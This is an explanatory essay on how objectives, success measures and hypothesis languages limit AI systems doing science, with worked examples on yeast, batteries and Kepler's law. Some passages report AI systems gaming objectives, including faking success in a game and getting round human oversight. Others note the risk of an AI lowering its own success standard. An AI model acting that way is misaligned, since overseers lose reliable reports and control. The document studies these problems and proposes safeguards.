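One common scoring rule is expected improvement. Let $f^*$ be the best yield so far and $f(x)$ the unknown yield of candidate $x$. If the model's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the score is

$$EI(x) = \mathbb{E}[\max(f(x)-f^*,\,0)] = (\mu(x)-f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-f^*}{\sigma(x)}$$

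Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The score rises with both the predicted yield and the uncertainty.

In an invented example, the best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts 71% for one candidate, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 66% for another, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected improvements are about 1.1 and 2.3 points, so the laboratory tries the second candidate. Its predicted yield is lower, but the prediction is uncertain enough that a large gain is possible.

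That is a real choice, and a chemist might not have made it, but the formula measures everything in units of yield. If the best conditions also produce a toxic by-product that the software wasn't set up to measure, the score stays the same, and no result in this loop can show that yield was the wrong thing to maximise.

Eve, the second robot scientist from King's group, was an early case. It worked on the first stages of drug discovery, and King credits it with establishing the architecture of self-driving laboratories. Eve ran compounds through assays, standard tests for a particular biological effect, and used the results to choose which compounds to test next. King says its main limitation was that the assays were pre-configured and the targets fixed, so Eve had no way to determine that its builders had picked a poor target.

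People also decide what kind of success to look for. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best point in an experimental space, whereas active learning improves the model of the whole space. King's example of active learning is BATCHIE, a method for designing tests of drug combinations. In a screen of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after observing about 4% of the possible experiments. A program that sought only the best combination would probably have run more experiments close to the best ones it had found and learned less about the rest.

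King gives a formula that covers both aims. The system should pick the experimental design $d$ with the highest expected utility:

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(y \mid d)}\,[U(d,y)]$$

where $y$ is a possible outcome and $U(d,y)$ is how useful that outcome would be. Almost any scientific aim fits this formula, but only because $U$ does all the work. King wants $U$ to include the time an experiment takes, the scarcity of samples, the safety risk and the expected importance of the knowledge. Somebody then has to decide how much importance is worth an hour of robot time.

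### Choosing a battery electrolyte

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses solid electrolytes as its running example because no single easily computed quantity captures everything a battery needs. MatterGen, a program that generates candidate materials, can target whatever property its user specifies, but the user still has to judge whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is the main obstacle in the field.

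A small calculation shows how much depends on that judgement. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Material | Conductivity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.5 |

Start with A and B, and let $w$ be the weight on conductivity, which leaves $1-w$ for stability. The totals are

$$S_A = 1.0w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.8w$$

$$S_B = 0.4w + 0.9(1-w) = 0.9 - 0.5w$$

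A scores higher than B only if $0.2 + 0.8w > 0.9 - 0.5w$, so $w$ must exceed $0.7/1.3$, or about 0.54. At a weight of 0.5, B scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. At 0.6, A does, 0.68 to 0.60. Whoever sets $w$ therefore determines which material is chosen, even if they have never heard of A or B and the software does all the searching.

Besides choosing the weight, someone has to choose what counts as perfect stability. Suppose a stricter definition lowers A's stability score to 0.1 and B's to 0.45. With equal weights, A now wins by 0.55 to 0.425, although neither material has changed.

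The winner also depends on the form of the function. On the original scores, C is a compromise that neither A nor B beats on both properties, but it can't win at any value of $w$, because B outscores it whenever $w$ is below about 0.62 and A outscores it whenever $w$ is above about 0.46. If the team instead scored each material by its worse property, C would win with 0.5, against 0.4 for B and 0.2 for A. A constraint that stability be at least 0.6 would leave only B.

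A system could take over some of these choices. It might simulate a whole battery, work out how each property affects the cost of driving a kilometre, and derive $w$ from that. Chemists would no longer have to guess the weight, which would make the system more autonomous. But a person would still have chosen to minimise cost rather than, say, fire risk. A laboratory can also put off the choice by reporting the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every measure. King cites Fast-Cat, a self-driving laboratory that did this for catalysts. All three materials in the example are on the front, so the team could see what it would give up by choosing each one. People would still have picked the two measures.

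Scientists also change their objectives as they learn. Bisht and colleagues imagine a system rewarded when simulation and experiment agree. If a material performs much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, the system might discard it, whereas a scientist might use the mismatch to find out what the simulation leaves out. Bisht and colleagues argue that the right reward for an investigation is hard to specify in advance because it should change with the evidence.

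### Why mathematics and programming suit fixed objectives

A fixed objective works best when the system has a fast, reliable verifier, a procedure for checking whether a candidate answer is correct. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is right. If a check takes a second, the system can test 10,000 candidates in under three hours. If a check takes a month of laboratory work, testing them one after another takes more than 800 years. A program that is nearly always wrong can therefore still make discoveries when checks take a second, but is useless when they take a month.

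Bisht and colleagues describe the same contrast with real methods. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation of a material's stability takes hours and gives only an approximate guide. An attempt to make the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result. Bisht and colleagues therefore limit their argument against autonomous discovery to the natural sciences and don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics.

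FunSearch uses a verifier to make up for an unreliable generator. A language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator rejects the invalid ones and scores the rest, and an evolutionary search builds on the best. King reports that FunSearch found new rules for packing items into bins and improved constructions for the cap-set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain grid with no three on a line. AlphaEvolve, a related Google DeepMind system, found better ways to multiply matrices. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, write that the new methods outperformed ones that had been the state of the art for over 50 years.

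A verifier only confirms that an answer meets the stated condition. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, even if the theorem is trivial or its formal statement isn't quite what the mathematician meant. Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in 2026, came with a precise definition of success that a human had written decades earlier, but most empirical problems have no such definition.

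### High scores without the intended result

When checking a result directly is impractical, researchers measure a proxy for it instead. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, searched for new crystals by predicting their stability and proposed 2.2 million structures. It did what its objective required, but that objective didn't include usefulness. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation by Cheetham and Seshadri, who asked whether the proposals were novel, whether anyone could make them and whether they would be useful. The overwhelming majority failed on at least one count. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures by the time of publication, but this isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of them.

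The gap between the score and the intention can be much wider in systems that learn by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. One system made it look as though it had succeeded in a video game by seeking out hallucinations caused by a drug in the game. Others got round human oversight in tasks that involved handling physical objects. The accounts were chosen because they were striking, so they can't show how often such behaviour occurs, but they do show that the problem isn't confined to one kind of AI.

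The freedom that lets AI systems find exploits also lets them make discoveries. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo made a move on the fifth line of the board that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the idea is now part of Go strategy. If its designers had rewarded conventional good play as well as winning, they might have trained it not to make that move.

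It is hard to repair an objective by adding rules, because each rule that blocks an exploit may also block a good idea that nobody has had yet. In Go, the rules separate the two by determining who wins. In a laboratory, a result that looks too good may be a discovery, a broken instrument or a loophole in the objective, and a person may have to find out which.

Even a sound measure becomes misleading if a system applies it many times and reports only the best result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) compares this to choosing a machine-learning model by its score on the test set, the data researchers should set aside for one final evaluation. AI scientists increase the risk because they can produce many candidates quickly. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and chance shifts each measured score by about 1 point. The best of the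 20 will score nearly 82% on average, even though it is no more accurate than the others.

An objective can also miss what makes a theory good. King lists several signs of a deep scientific law, including the range of phenomena it explains and the number of separate laws it unifies. He argues that predictive accuracy alone can't capture them. A system scored on predicting the positions of the planets would score no higher for discovering that the same law also covers falling apples and tides. King considers this breadth part of what makes Newton's laws deeper than Kepler's.

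### Can a system set its own objectives?

In one sense, AI systems already decide what counts as success, because they set sub-goals, which are targets they expect to help with a larger goal. For example, one of the robot-navigation loops described earlier set its own threshold for success. Fujimura's agents wrote their own research questions, so they also had to decide what evidence would answer them.

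AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, shows how far this can go under a fixed objective. Its creators defined what counted as winning but gave it no patterns to aim for. Dharna and colleagues quote one of them, David Silver, on the opening patterns that Go players had refined over thousands of years. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered these patterns, then dropped some in favour of its own.

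Some methods go further and give no specific target. A novelty reward pays a system for results unlike its earlier ones. One version is

$$N(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(b, b_i)$$

where $b$ is a description of the new result, $b_1$ to $b_k$ are the $k$ most similar earlier results, and $d$ measures how far apart two descriptions are. A chemistry robot with this reward would look for products unlike any it had made before. But its designers would have chosen what goes into the description. If $b$ recorded only colour, a familiar substance with a new dye in it would count as more novel than a new kind of molecule that happened to be white.

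A surprise reward increases with the difference between what the system predicted and what it observed. This encourages the system to investigate what it can't yet predict, but random readings from a broken sensor will keep generating rewards indefinitely. An information-gain reward depends on how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about a set of hypotheses. The scoring rule that gave an experiment up to three bits for separating eight candidate models is a simple example. A broken sensor is less of a problem for this reward, because random readings don't help to separate the hypotheses. But one bit of information about a trivial question earns as much as one bit about an important one, unless someone adds a measure of importance.

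People set all of these objectives, in the sense that they write the reward formula and decide what it applies to. That alone doesn't show that a system doesn't set its own goals, because scientists don't choose to be born curious either, and they still get credit for choosing what to be curious about. More informative questions are how much the reward leaves open and whether the system can revise it. A reward for yield fixes the target completely, while a reward for novelty lets the system choose the target but still fixes what counts as new. A chemist can decide halfway through a project that both are poor guides and argue for something else.

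In their review *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional neural networks are poorly suited to deciding what counts as success, because their training requires data and an objective, which are among the things science has to discover. But even if developers train a language model on a fixed objective, an agent built on that model can still propose a measure of success for a particular project and replace it when the results look wrong. Whether it does this well has to be tested.

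An agent that decides what counts as success could make its task easier by lowering the standard. Zenil and colleagues point out that the AI that generates a hypothesis may also judge whether it succeeded. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before they run a simulation or an experiment. A system could still change its measure of success for a good reason, but if the entry included the original measure, others could see that the change came after the results.

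### Ability and authority

A system might be able to rank research goals without having the right to decide between them. King writes that an AI system "cannot autonomously determine which human needs should receive priority". This could mean that the system lacks the ability or that it lacks the authority, and the case that it lacks the authority is stronger.

Suppose one research programme would save 1,000 people who would each live another 8 years, and another would save 300 children who would each live another 70. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (21,000 against 8,000). A computer can do this arithmetic faster than any committee and might forecast the numbers better. But no experiment shows whether to count lives or years, so greater scientific ability doesn't settle that choice.

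In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025), Chenhao Tan argues that science is mainly a problem of allocating limited money, time and attention. Funders choose proposals, and scientists choose which ideas to test and which papers to read. Tan holds that these choices depend on values and that nobody can hold an AI accountable for them, however well it chooses. He has an interest in this conclusion because his essay introduces a platform where scientists rate research ideas, but the argument doesn't depend on the platform.

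Research ethics treats honest mistakes differently from those made knowingly or recklessly. Resnik and colleagues argue that because AI has no moral agency, people could label every mistake it makes as honest. They want autonomous research to remain consistent with human values, including concern for animals and the environment.

The need for accountability doesn't necessarily mean that people must make every choice themselves. A hospital answers for the equipment it uses, and a funding agency could answer for a program that ranks its grant applications. But accountability does require a person or institution that could have decided otherwise and must bear the consequences. An official who approves a thousand machine-made rankings a day without reading them hardly meets that description.

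Zenil and colleagues propose graded autonomy, under which AI systems act independently in low-risk fields with plenty of data, while people keep responsibility for interpretation elsewhere. The boundary would move as the systems improve. To find it, they suggest measuring how long research takes, and they write the time for a mixed team as

$$T_{H+M} = T_H + T_M + C_{\mathrm{int}}$$

where $T_H$ is human time, $T_M$ is machine time and $C_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the time lost to coordination. Teamwork is worthwhile, they say, when $T_{H+M}$ is less than both $T_H$ and $T_M$. Taken literally, this can never happen, because a sum of positive times is always larger than each of its parts. The test makes sense only if the terms in the sum are the times each side spends on its share of the work, and the comparison is with the time each would need for the whole job. If a person needs 100 days alone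 and a machine 60, a team might need 10 days of human work, 20 of machine work and 5 of coordination, which makes 35.

Speed is a reasonable guide to whether a person or a machine should run an experiment or analyse its results, but a poor guide to who should set the goal, because a machine can quickly reach the wrong goal.

Zenil and colleagues also make the strongest case against human control. They warn that keeping people in every loop may confine research to familiar hypotheses, and they cite medical studies in which human involvement didn't reliably help. In one study of 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks, AI assistance improved some radiologists' performance but worsened others'. People who check an AI's work may also adopt its errors. In another study, experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from 82% to 45.5% when the AI gave them wrong suggestions.

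This evidence counts against making people approve each step. It is little help in deciding who should choose the goal, because nobody in these studies chose which disease to look for. There is also some evidence for keeping people involved. Bisht and colleagues cite a controlled study in which the best scientific work came from collaboration between people and AI, and quality fell under full automation.

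The reply is stronger for goals that people can't understand. Zenil and colleagues compare the future of science to the way Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, changed his style after studying games by the program AlphaZero. They say he adopted its aims without reconstructing its reasoning. In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), a news report on the review, Zenil says people may have to choose between limiting discovery to what humans can understand and letting machines go further.

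In applied research, people can set a goal such as curing malaria and check whether patients recover, even if nobody can follow the reasoning that led to the drug. The goal is harder to separate from the reasoning in basic research, because the goal is often to understand something. If a machine produces a theory that predicts every measurement but that nobody can understand, people have to decide whether that counts as success, and they can't settle the question with better measurements.

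## The languages in which hypotheses are stated

A system with a problem and a measure of success still needs a language in which to write down candidate answers. King writes that a scientist "can discover only what its language enables it to represent". A set of adjustable numbers counts as a language in this sense, just as English does. The table gives invented hypotheses about yeast in five such languages.

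| Language | A hypothesis in that language | Limit or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical parameters | The growth rate in a given equation is 0.35 per hour | Can't express that the equation has the wrong form |
| Equations | Growth rate is $rs/(K+s)$, where $s$ is the amount of sugar | Can't express an influence that isn't among the supplied variables |
| Logical rules | A strain without gene G grows only if the medium contains arginine | Can't express a relation that isn't in the supplied vocabulary |
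| Programs | A simulation in which each cell uses up one sugar before it makes the enzymes for another | Can express any model a computer can run, but there are far too many programs to search |
| English | Starving cells give up growth to protect themselves | Can express almost anything, including statements too vague to test |

King prefers formal languages, such as logic and mathematics, because their statements have exact meanings that software can check. He still thinks science needs English, since scientists can use it to describe something new before a suitable formal vocabulary exists.

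### Searching for laws and for concepts

BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, searched tables of numbers for equations by looking for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. This kind of search can recover Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, $D$, to its orbital period, $P$. In the table, both quantities are 1 for the Earth.

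| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program tries their ratio, $D/P$. The ratio falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. This rises while $D/P$ falls, so the program multiplies these terms and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is constant.

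King values BACON for showing that a machine can carry out part of scientific discovery as a series of explicit steps. But somebody had to choose distance and period as the quantities to compare. Newton's explanation of Kepler's third law, a force between the planet and the sun, isn't a ratio or product of those quantities.

Newer programs search a much larger space of equations, though people still supply the terms from which the equations are built. One method, SINDy, assumes that a few terms from a library of candidate functions govern how a system changes over time. Suppose the library for a swinging pendulum contains the angle $\theta$ but not its sine, although the true force is proportional to $\sin\theta$. At an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), using $\theta$ instead causes an error of only 0.2%, which measurement noise could easily hide. At 1.5 radians (86 degrees), the error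 is 50%. A researcher who tried only small swings would have no reason to suspect that the library lacked the right function.

A system can also build part of its own language. King describes a method that trains a neural network to find new coordinates for the data while looking for a simple equation in those coordinates. This can help because an equation that is complicated in one coordinate system may be simple in another.

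Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO, from the 1970s and 1980s, searched for concepts as well as laws. AM modified elementary ideas about sets to produce new mathematical concepts and conjectures. EURISKO could also modify the rules of thumb that guided its search. Lenat later attributed part of AM's success to the close fit between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language in which AM wrote its concepts. If he was right, his choice of Lisp had already put many good ideas only a few small changes away from the ideas AM started with. King regards the underlying problem of how a machine can invent concepts its designers didn't specify as still unsolved.

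### What one new concept can add

Suppose a biologist describes yeast strains by ten yes-or-no attributes, labelled $a$ to $j$, and wants a rule that picks out the strains that survive heat. The simplest language allows only conjunctions, which are lists of conditions that must all hold, such as "$a$ and not $c$". A conjunction can require an attribute to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. This gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ consistent conjunctions, all of which a computer can check in moments.

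Ten attributes allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ kinds of strain. A general Boolean rule can accept or reject each kind separately, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Conjunctions can express only a tiny fraction of these rules, and they cannot express some very simple ones.

Suppose a strain survives if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true. The right conjunction would have to accept strains with $a$ but not $b$, and strains with $b$ but not $a$. It couldn't include any condition on $a$ or $b$, because every such condition excludes one of the two groups. But without a condition on either, it also accepts strains that have both, so no conjunction works, however many strains the biologist tests.

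Adding an eleventh attribute, $p$, which is true when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, reduces the rule to the single word $p$. The larger language has at most $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ conjunctions, so the search takes only about three times as long as before, and it can now find a rule that was previously impossible to state. Adding $p$ is a simple case of predicate invention, the step that Adam needed but couldn't take when it misjudged the gene BCY1.

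If the biologist instead allowed all $2^{1024}$ rules from the start, the experiments would give no information about untested kinds of strain. After tests on $k$ of the 1,024 kinds, $2^{1024-k}$ rules still fit every result, and exactly half of them accept each untested kind. To predict anything, a system needs either a restricted language or a reason to prefer some rules to others. Scientists often prefer the simplest rule, but as King points out, simplicity also depends on the language. Without $p$, the rule for heat survival takes nine words ("$a$ and not $b$, or $b$ and not $a$").

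The hard part is finding $p$. There are 45 pairs of attributes and ten ways to combine each pair so that both attributes matter, which gives 450 candidate concepts. Another 26,160 concepts combine three attributes, and more than 13 million combine four.

Even so, $p$ is only an abbreviation, since a richer language could spell it out. But many scientific concepts don't abbreviate anything a scientist has recorded. Two tall pea plants can look the same, yet when each fertilises itself, one has only tall offspring while about a quarter of the other's are short. No combination of visible traits distinguishes the two parents. Gregor Mendel explained the difference with hereditary factors that he couldn't see. A program that could only combine each plant's visible traits would never have arrived at these factors.

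### Abduction and inductive logic programming

Mendel's reasoning was an example of abduction, the inference of a hypothesis that would explain an observation if it were true. In logic, the task is to find a hypothesis $H$ that is consistent with the existing theory $T$ and satisfies

$$T \land H \models O$$

which means that the theory and the hypothesis together entail the observation $O$. Suppose the theory is that yeast can't grow without arginine in its food if it lacks one of the enzymes for making arginine. A biologist removes gene G and observes that the strain now needs arginine. The theory alone doesn't entail this. It does if one adds the hypothesis that G encodes one of those enzymes.

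G might also switch on a different gene, which encodes the enzyme. The observation follows from this hypothesis too, so only a further experiment can distinguish the two. A program whose vocabulary includes "encodes" but not "switches on" can't state the second hypothesis, so it won't propose that experiment.

Inductive logic programming automates this kind of reasoning and also learns general rules from examples. The user supplies the examples and some background knowledge, and the program returns rules that a computer can run. It might return this invented rule about toxic molecules:

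`toxic(M) :- contains(M, A), nitrogen(A), bonded(A, B), in_ring(B).`

One hypothesis, put in English, is that a molecule is toxic if it contains a nitrogen atom bonded to an atom in a ring. A spreadsheet that lists only each molecule's weight and its number of atoms of each element couldn't express this, because the rule depends on how the atoms connect. But someone still has to supply the relations the rule uses, such as `bonded`.

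*Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024) applies logic programming to a model of the bacterium *E. coli* that is 90 times as complex as the yeast pathway that King's group studied in 2004. The program repeatedly eliminates hypotheses that conflict with experimental results. Better algorithms let it handle the larger model, but its hypotheses still pair genes with enzymes, as the earlier ones did.

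### When every available model is wrong

Bayes' theorem can make a bad model look nearly certain. Suppose two models predict the result of a measurement, and each allows for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Model A predicts 10 and model B predicts 12, and they start at even odds. The result is 16. B predicted this much better than A did, and the Bayes factor in its favor is

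$$e^{\left[(16-10)^2-(16-12)^2\right]/2} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

A system that compares only these two models would give B a probability of more than 99.99%. But both models are probably wrong, because the result is four standard deviations from B's prediction, and a miss that large would happen only about once in 16,000 measurements if B were true.

The probabilities can't reveal this because they must add up to 1 across the models on the list. King wants a separate check on fit and recommends posterior predictive checks, in which the system generates artificial data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. He also suggests adding an explicit term for model discrepancy, the systematic difference between reality and the model's best possible output.

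These checks are less reliable when the model has many adjustable parameters. A simulation that leaves out an important process may still fit the data because misleading parameter values compensate for the omission. A system can guard against this by testing the model under conditions it wasn't fitted to, such as the wide swings for the pendulum.

Noticing that a result contradicts a theory doesn't provide the concept needed to explain it. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for crystals whose atoms repeat at regular intervals. Bisht and colleagues argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded this finding because it contradicted the literature. A good check would have flagged the pattern instead, but a failed check would have been equally consistent with a faulty instrument. Explaining the pattern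 required a new concept, the quasicrystal, whose atoms are ordered but don't repeat at regular intervals.

### The Chalmers yeast study

King's group recently built a system that has a much larger vocabulary than Adam's and also uses language models. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how it looked for links between yeast's nutrients and its resistance to stress. The group, based mainly at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, set it up as follows:

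1. The researchers built a database of about 60,000 relations from public sources. These cover the traits of strains that lack one gene, interactions between proteins and chemicals, and yeast metabolism.
2. An inductive logic programming system searched the database for recurring patterns. It produced 735 logic programs, each of which describes a group of strains.
3. A regression model linked these groups to earlier measurements of amino acids in 4,678 strains. This gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids.
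4. Language models designed experiments for selected hypotheses and translated the plans into a form that the laboratory's machines could use.
5. Robots grew the yeast, and a mass spectrometer measured the substances inside the cells.

One logic program picked out strains with reduced resistance to lithium, and the regression model associated that group with low arginine. The system therefore predicted that extra arginine would help yeast withstand lithium, but arginine made little difference in the robots' tests.

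Brunnsåker and colleagues assessed nine hypotheses, one of them with data they already had. Three effects went in the predicted direction, three went in the opposite direction, and three were unclear. Nine tests are too few to estimate how often the other candidates would succeed, but the results suggest that a hypothesis can fit tens of thousands of recorded facts and still easily fail.

Several results were new. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53%, and each millimole per litre of arginine worsened the damage by 19% beyond the two substances' separate effects. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, a compound that cells also produce. Lysine protected yeast against the stress of a strong sugar solution, although the system had predicted the reverse.

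The system also followed up a wrong prediction about glutamate and formic acid. It used its experimental measurements to rank the substances inside the cells by how well they predicted growth. The highest-ranked substance available in the laboratory was aminoadipate, which wasn't among the original 16 amino acids. In a new experiment, aminoadipate improved growth under formic acid by about 7% for each millimole per litre. Aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic to yeast, so part of this effect may arise only because a second poison can do less damage to cells that are already badly affected.

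The control for the glutamate experiment showed a much larger effect. Alanine, which the system had picked as a comparison, almost cancelled the damage from formic acid, but none of the nine hypotheses is about alanine and formic acid. A biologist who saw that result might well have set all other work aside to pursue it.

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limitations. That scope includes the hypothesis language. The researchers kept only observations that their laboratory could act on, and they gave hypotheses the general form "if A, then B", where A is something the laboratory can bring about and B is something it can measure. They also assumed a linear relationship between a group of strains and its amino acid levels.

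The standard vocabulary for yeast traits describes how a mutant differs from a normal strain. It couldn't express the hypothesis that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better, because that hypothesis isn't about a particular mutant. The researchers added the missing terms by hand, so humans did the predicate invention in this study.

The experiments then exposed another gap in the language. For three hypotheses, adding a nutrient failed to raise its level inside the cells as expected. The researchers suspect that in some cases the real cause was a substance the cells made from the nutrient. But the system's hypotheses were about amounts, and it had no way to describe the flow of material through a series of reactions. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest adding flows and nonlinear effects, but they warn that the resulting hypotheses could be harder to interpret.

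People also prepared solutions, moved some plates and files between machines, and reviewed the experiments for safety.

### Do language models remove the limit?

A language model can write English and code, so the hypotheses it can state are not limited to those a fixed language can express. Scientists often introduce new concepts in ordinary prose, and a system that writes prose and programs could have described the regulation of enzymes, or flows of material through a cell, without waiting for a programmer to add the terms. This ability removes the restriction that caused Adam's mistake.

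The system can't necessarily use every hypothesis it can state. In tests of the Chalmers system, the language models struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions, confusing the direction of effects and misreading which conditions had to hold together. Brunnsåker and colleagues think newer models might do better. Someone also has to connect each statement to a measurement, and an English sentence about cells "protecting themselves" doesn't specify one.

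A bigger problem is that a hypothesis can be possible to state but very unlikely to come up. A language model assigns some probability to every text it could write. If it would propose a particular hypothesis with probability $q$ each time, the chance that the hypothesis appears at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of generating a particular hypothesis on each attempt, it has about a 1% chance of generating it in 10,000 attempts. If it did, it would still have to recognise the hypothesis among 9,999 others. In practice, such a hypothesis is nearly as inaccessible as one the language can't express.

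Unequal probabilities are also useful because, as the example with ten attributes showed, a system that can state every rule learns nothing unless it prefers some rules to others. A language model gets its preferences from what people have written, so it favors familiar ideas. This saves a lot of work, since most strange ideas are wrong, but it is a handicap when the right answer is strange.

Equation discovery gives some evidence of how much models rely on familiarity. King notes that standard tests contain famous equations that models have probably seen in training. LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses transformed and synthetic problems to make memorising less useful. The best systems at the time found the exact equation for fewer than half of the problems. Today's models may do better, and a person might not score well either.

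Language models can also produce results that specialists don't expect. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, it connected a problem in geometry with deep results from algebraic number theory. According to King, experts had missed this surprising construction. People had been unlikely to propose it, although mathematicians already had the concepts it required.

### How preference training narrows the choice

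After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to produce more of the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Bisht and colleagues argue that this is the wrong objective for generating hypotheses, because the raters' preferences reflect the same scientific consensus as the training text. They cite a 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues, which found that such training measurably reduced the diversity of a model's outputs.

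A standard mathematical description of this training shows why that can happen. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its rating, the ideal result of the training is a model with probabilities

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose ten hypotheses each start with a probability of 10%, and raters score the most familiar one a single point higher than the rest. With $\beta = 0.5$, its probability rises to 45%, and each of the others falls to about 6%. The raters needn't have thought the other nine were bad.

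The narrowing may also spread from one model to another. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model picked up another's tendencies by training only on number sequences the other had generated. A developer who trains a new model on an older one's output could therefore pass on the older model's preferences without noticing.

### The hypothesis hivemind

Bisht and colleagues tested whether different models propose similar hypotheses, in an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind". They used three models each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. The tasks were based on 102 papers, 50 from a workshop on AI for materials and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out which hypothesis those experiments tested. In the other, it read the full paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond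 it. Each model did each task ten times per paper, which produced 24,480 hypotheses.

The researchers converted every hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. They expected high similarity in the first task, because it has a right answer, and much more variety in the second.

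| Papers | Task | Two answers from one model | Answers from two providers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Recover the hypothesis | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Materials | Propose a new one | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Biology | Recover the hypothesis | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Biology | Propose a new one | 0.76 | 0.69 |

New hypotheses were more varied, but asking another company's model produced only slightly more variety than asking the same model again. For comparison, new hypotheses about different papers had an average similarity of 0.39 for materials and 0.30 for biology.

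The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained. They used the Vendi score,

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of hypotheses. Ten identical hypotheses score 1 and ten completely unrelated ones score 10. (If the ten hypotheses in the preference-training example were unrelated, the same formula would put their effective number at about 6.7 after training.) For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and one hypothesis from each of ten models scored 3.6. For biology, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1. A laboratory that consulted ten models instead of one would thus get about 20% more variety.

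This is good evidence that switching models is a poor way to get different ideas from the same prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the models are less imaginative than scientists, because nobody asked scientists to do the task. Ten specialists who read the same paper might also suggest much the same next step. Bisht and colleagues cite one comparison with people, a test that asks for words with unrelated meanings. Leading models scored below the average of the top half of human participants, but they could have scored above a typical person. Naming unrelated words is also very different from forming a hypothesis.

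The prompt also made similar answers more likely, because it required a single hypothesis that "logically extends" the paper and addresses a gap or open question identified in it. If a paper names two open questions, most answers will probably concern one of them. The ten attempts were also independent, so a model had no access to its earlier answers and couldn't avoid repeating them. Asking for ten conflicting hypotheses might have produced a very different score.

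Embeddings can place two sentences close together when they share a subject but make opposite claims. "More lithium raises conductivity" and "more lithium lowers conductivity" call for the same experiment, but a scientist would count them as two rival hypotheses. The comparison across papers shows that the embeddings distinguish topics, but not that they distinguish ideas about the same topic.

The experiment also can't show that preference training caused the similarity, because it didn't include versions of the models from before that training. The models had probably learned from much of the same literature, which could have made their answers similar anyway. Bisht and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with their explanation.

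### Can language models invent useful concepts?

Older methods of predicate invention were slow and often produced concepts with no clear meaning. King thinks language models make predicate invention more promising because they can suggest meaningful names, definitions and relations. He cites a 2026 test by Yu and colleagues in which a language model proposed concepts and rules and Prolog, a logic-programming language, checked them. King reports that this checking substantially improved the success rate of the invented concepts.

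A logical check can't show whether a concept is any good, though. Suppose that strains 3, 7 and 12 survive heat, and a model invents the concept "robust", defined as being strain 3, 7 or 12. The rule "robust strains survive" is consistent and explains every observation, but it predicts nothing about untested strains.

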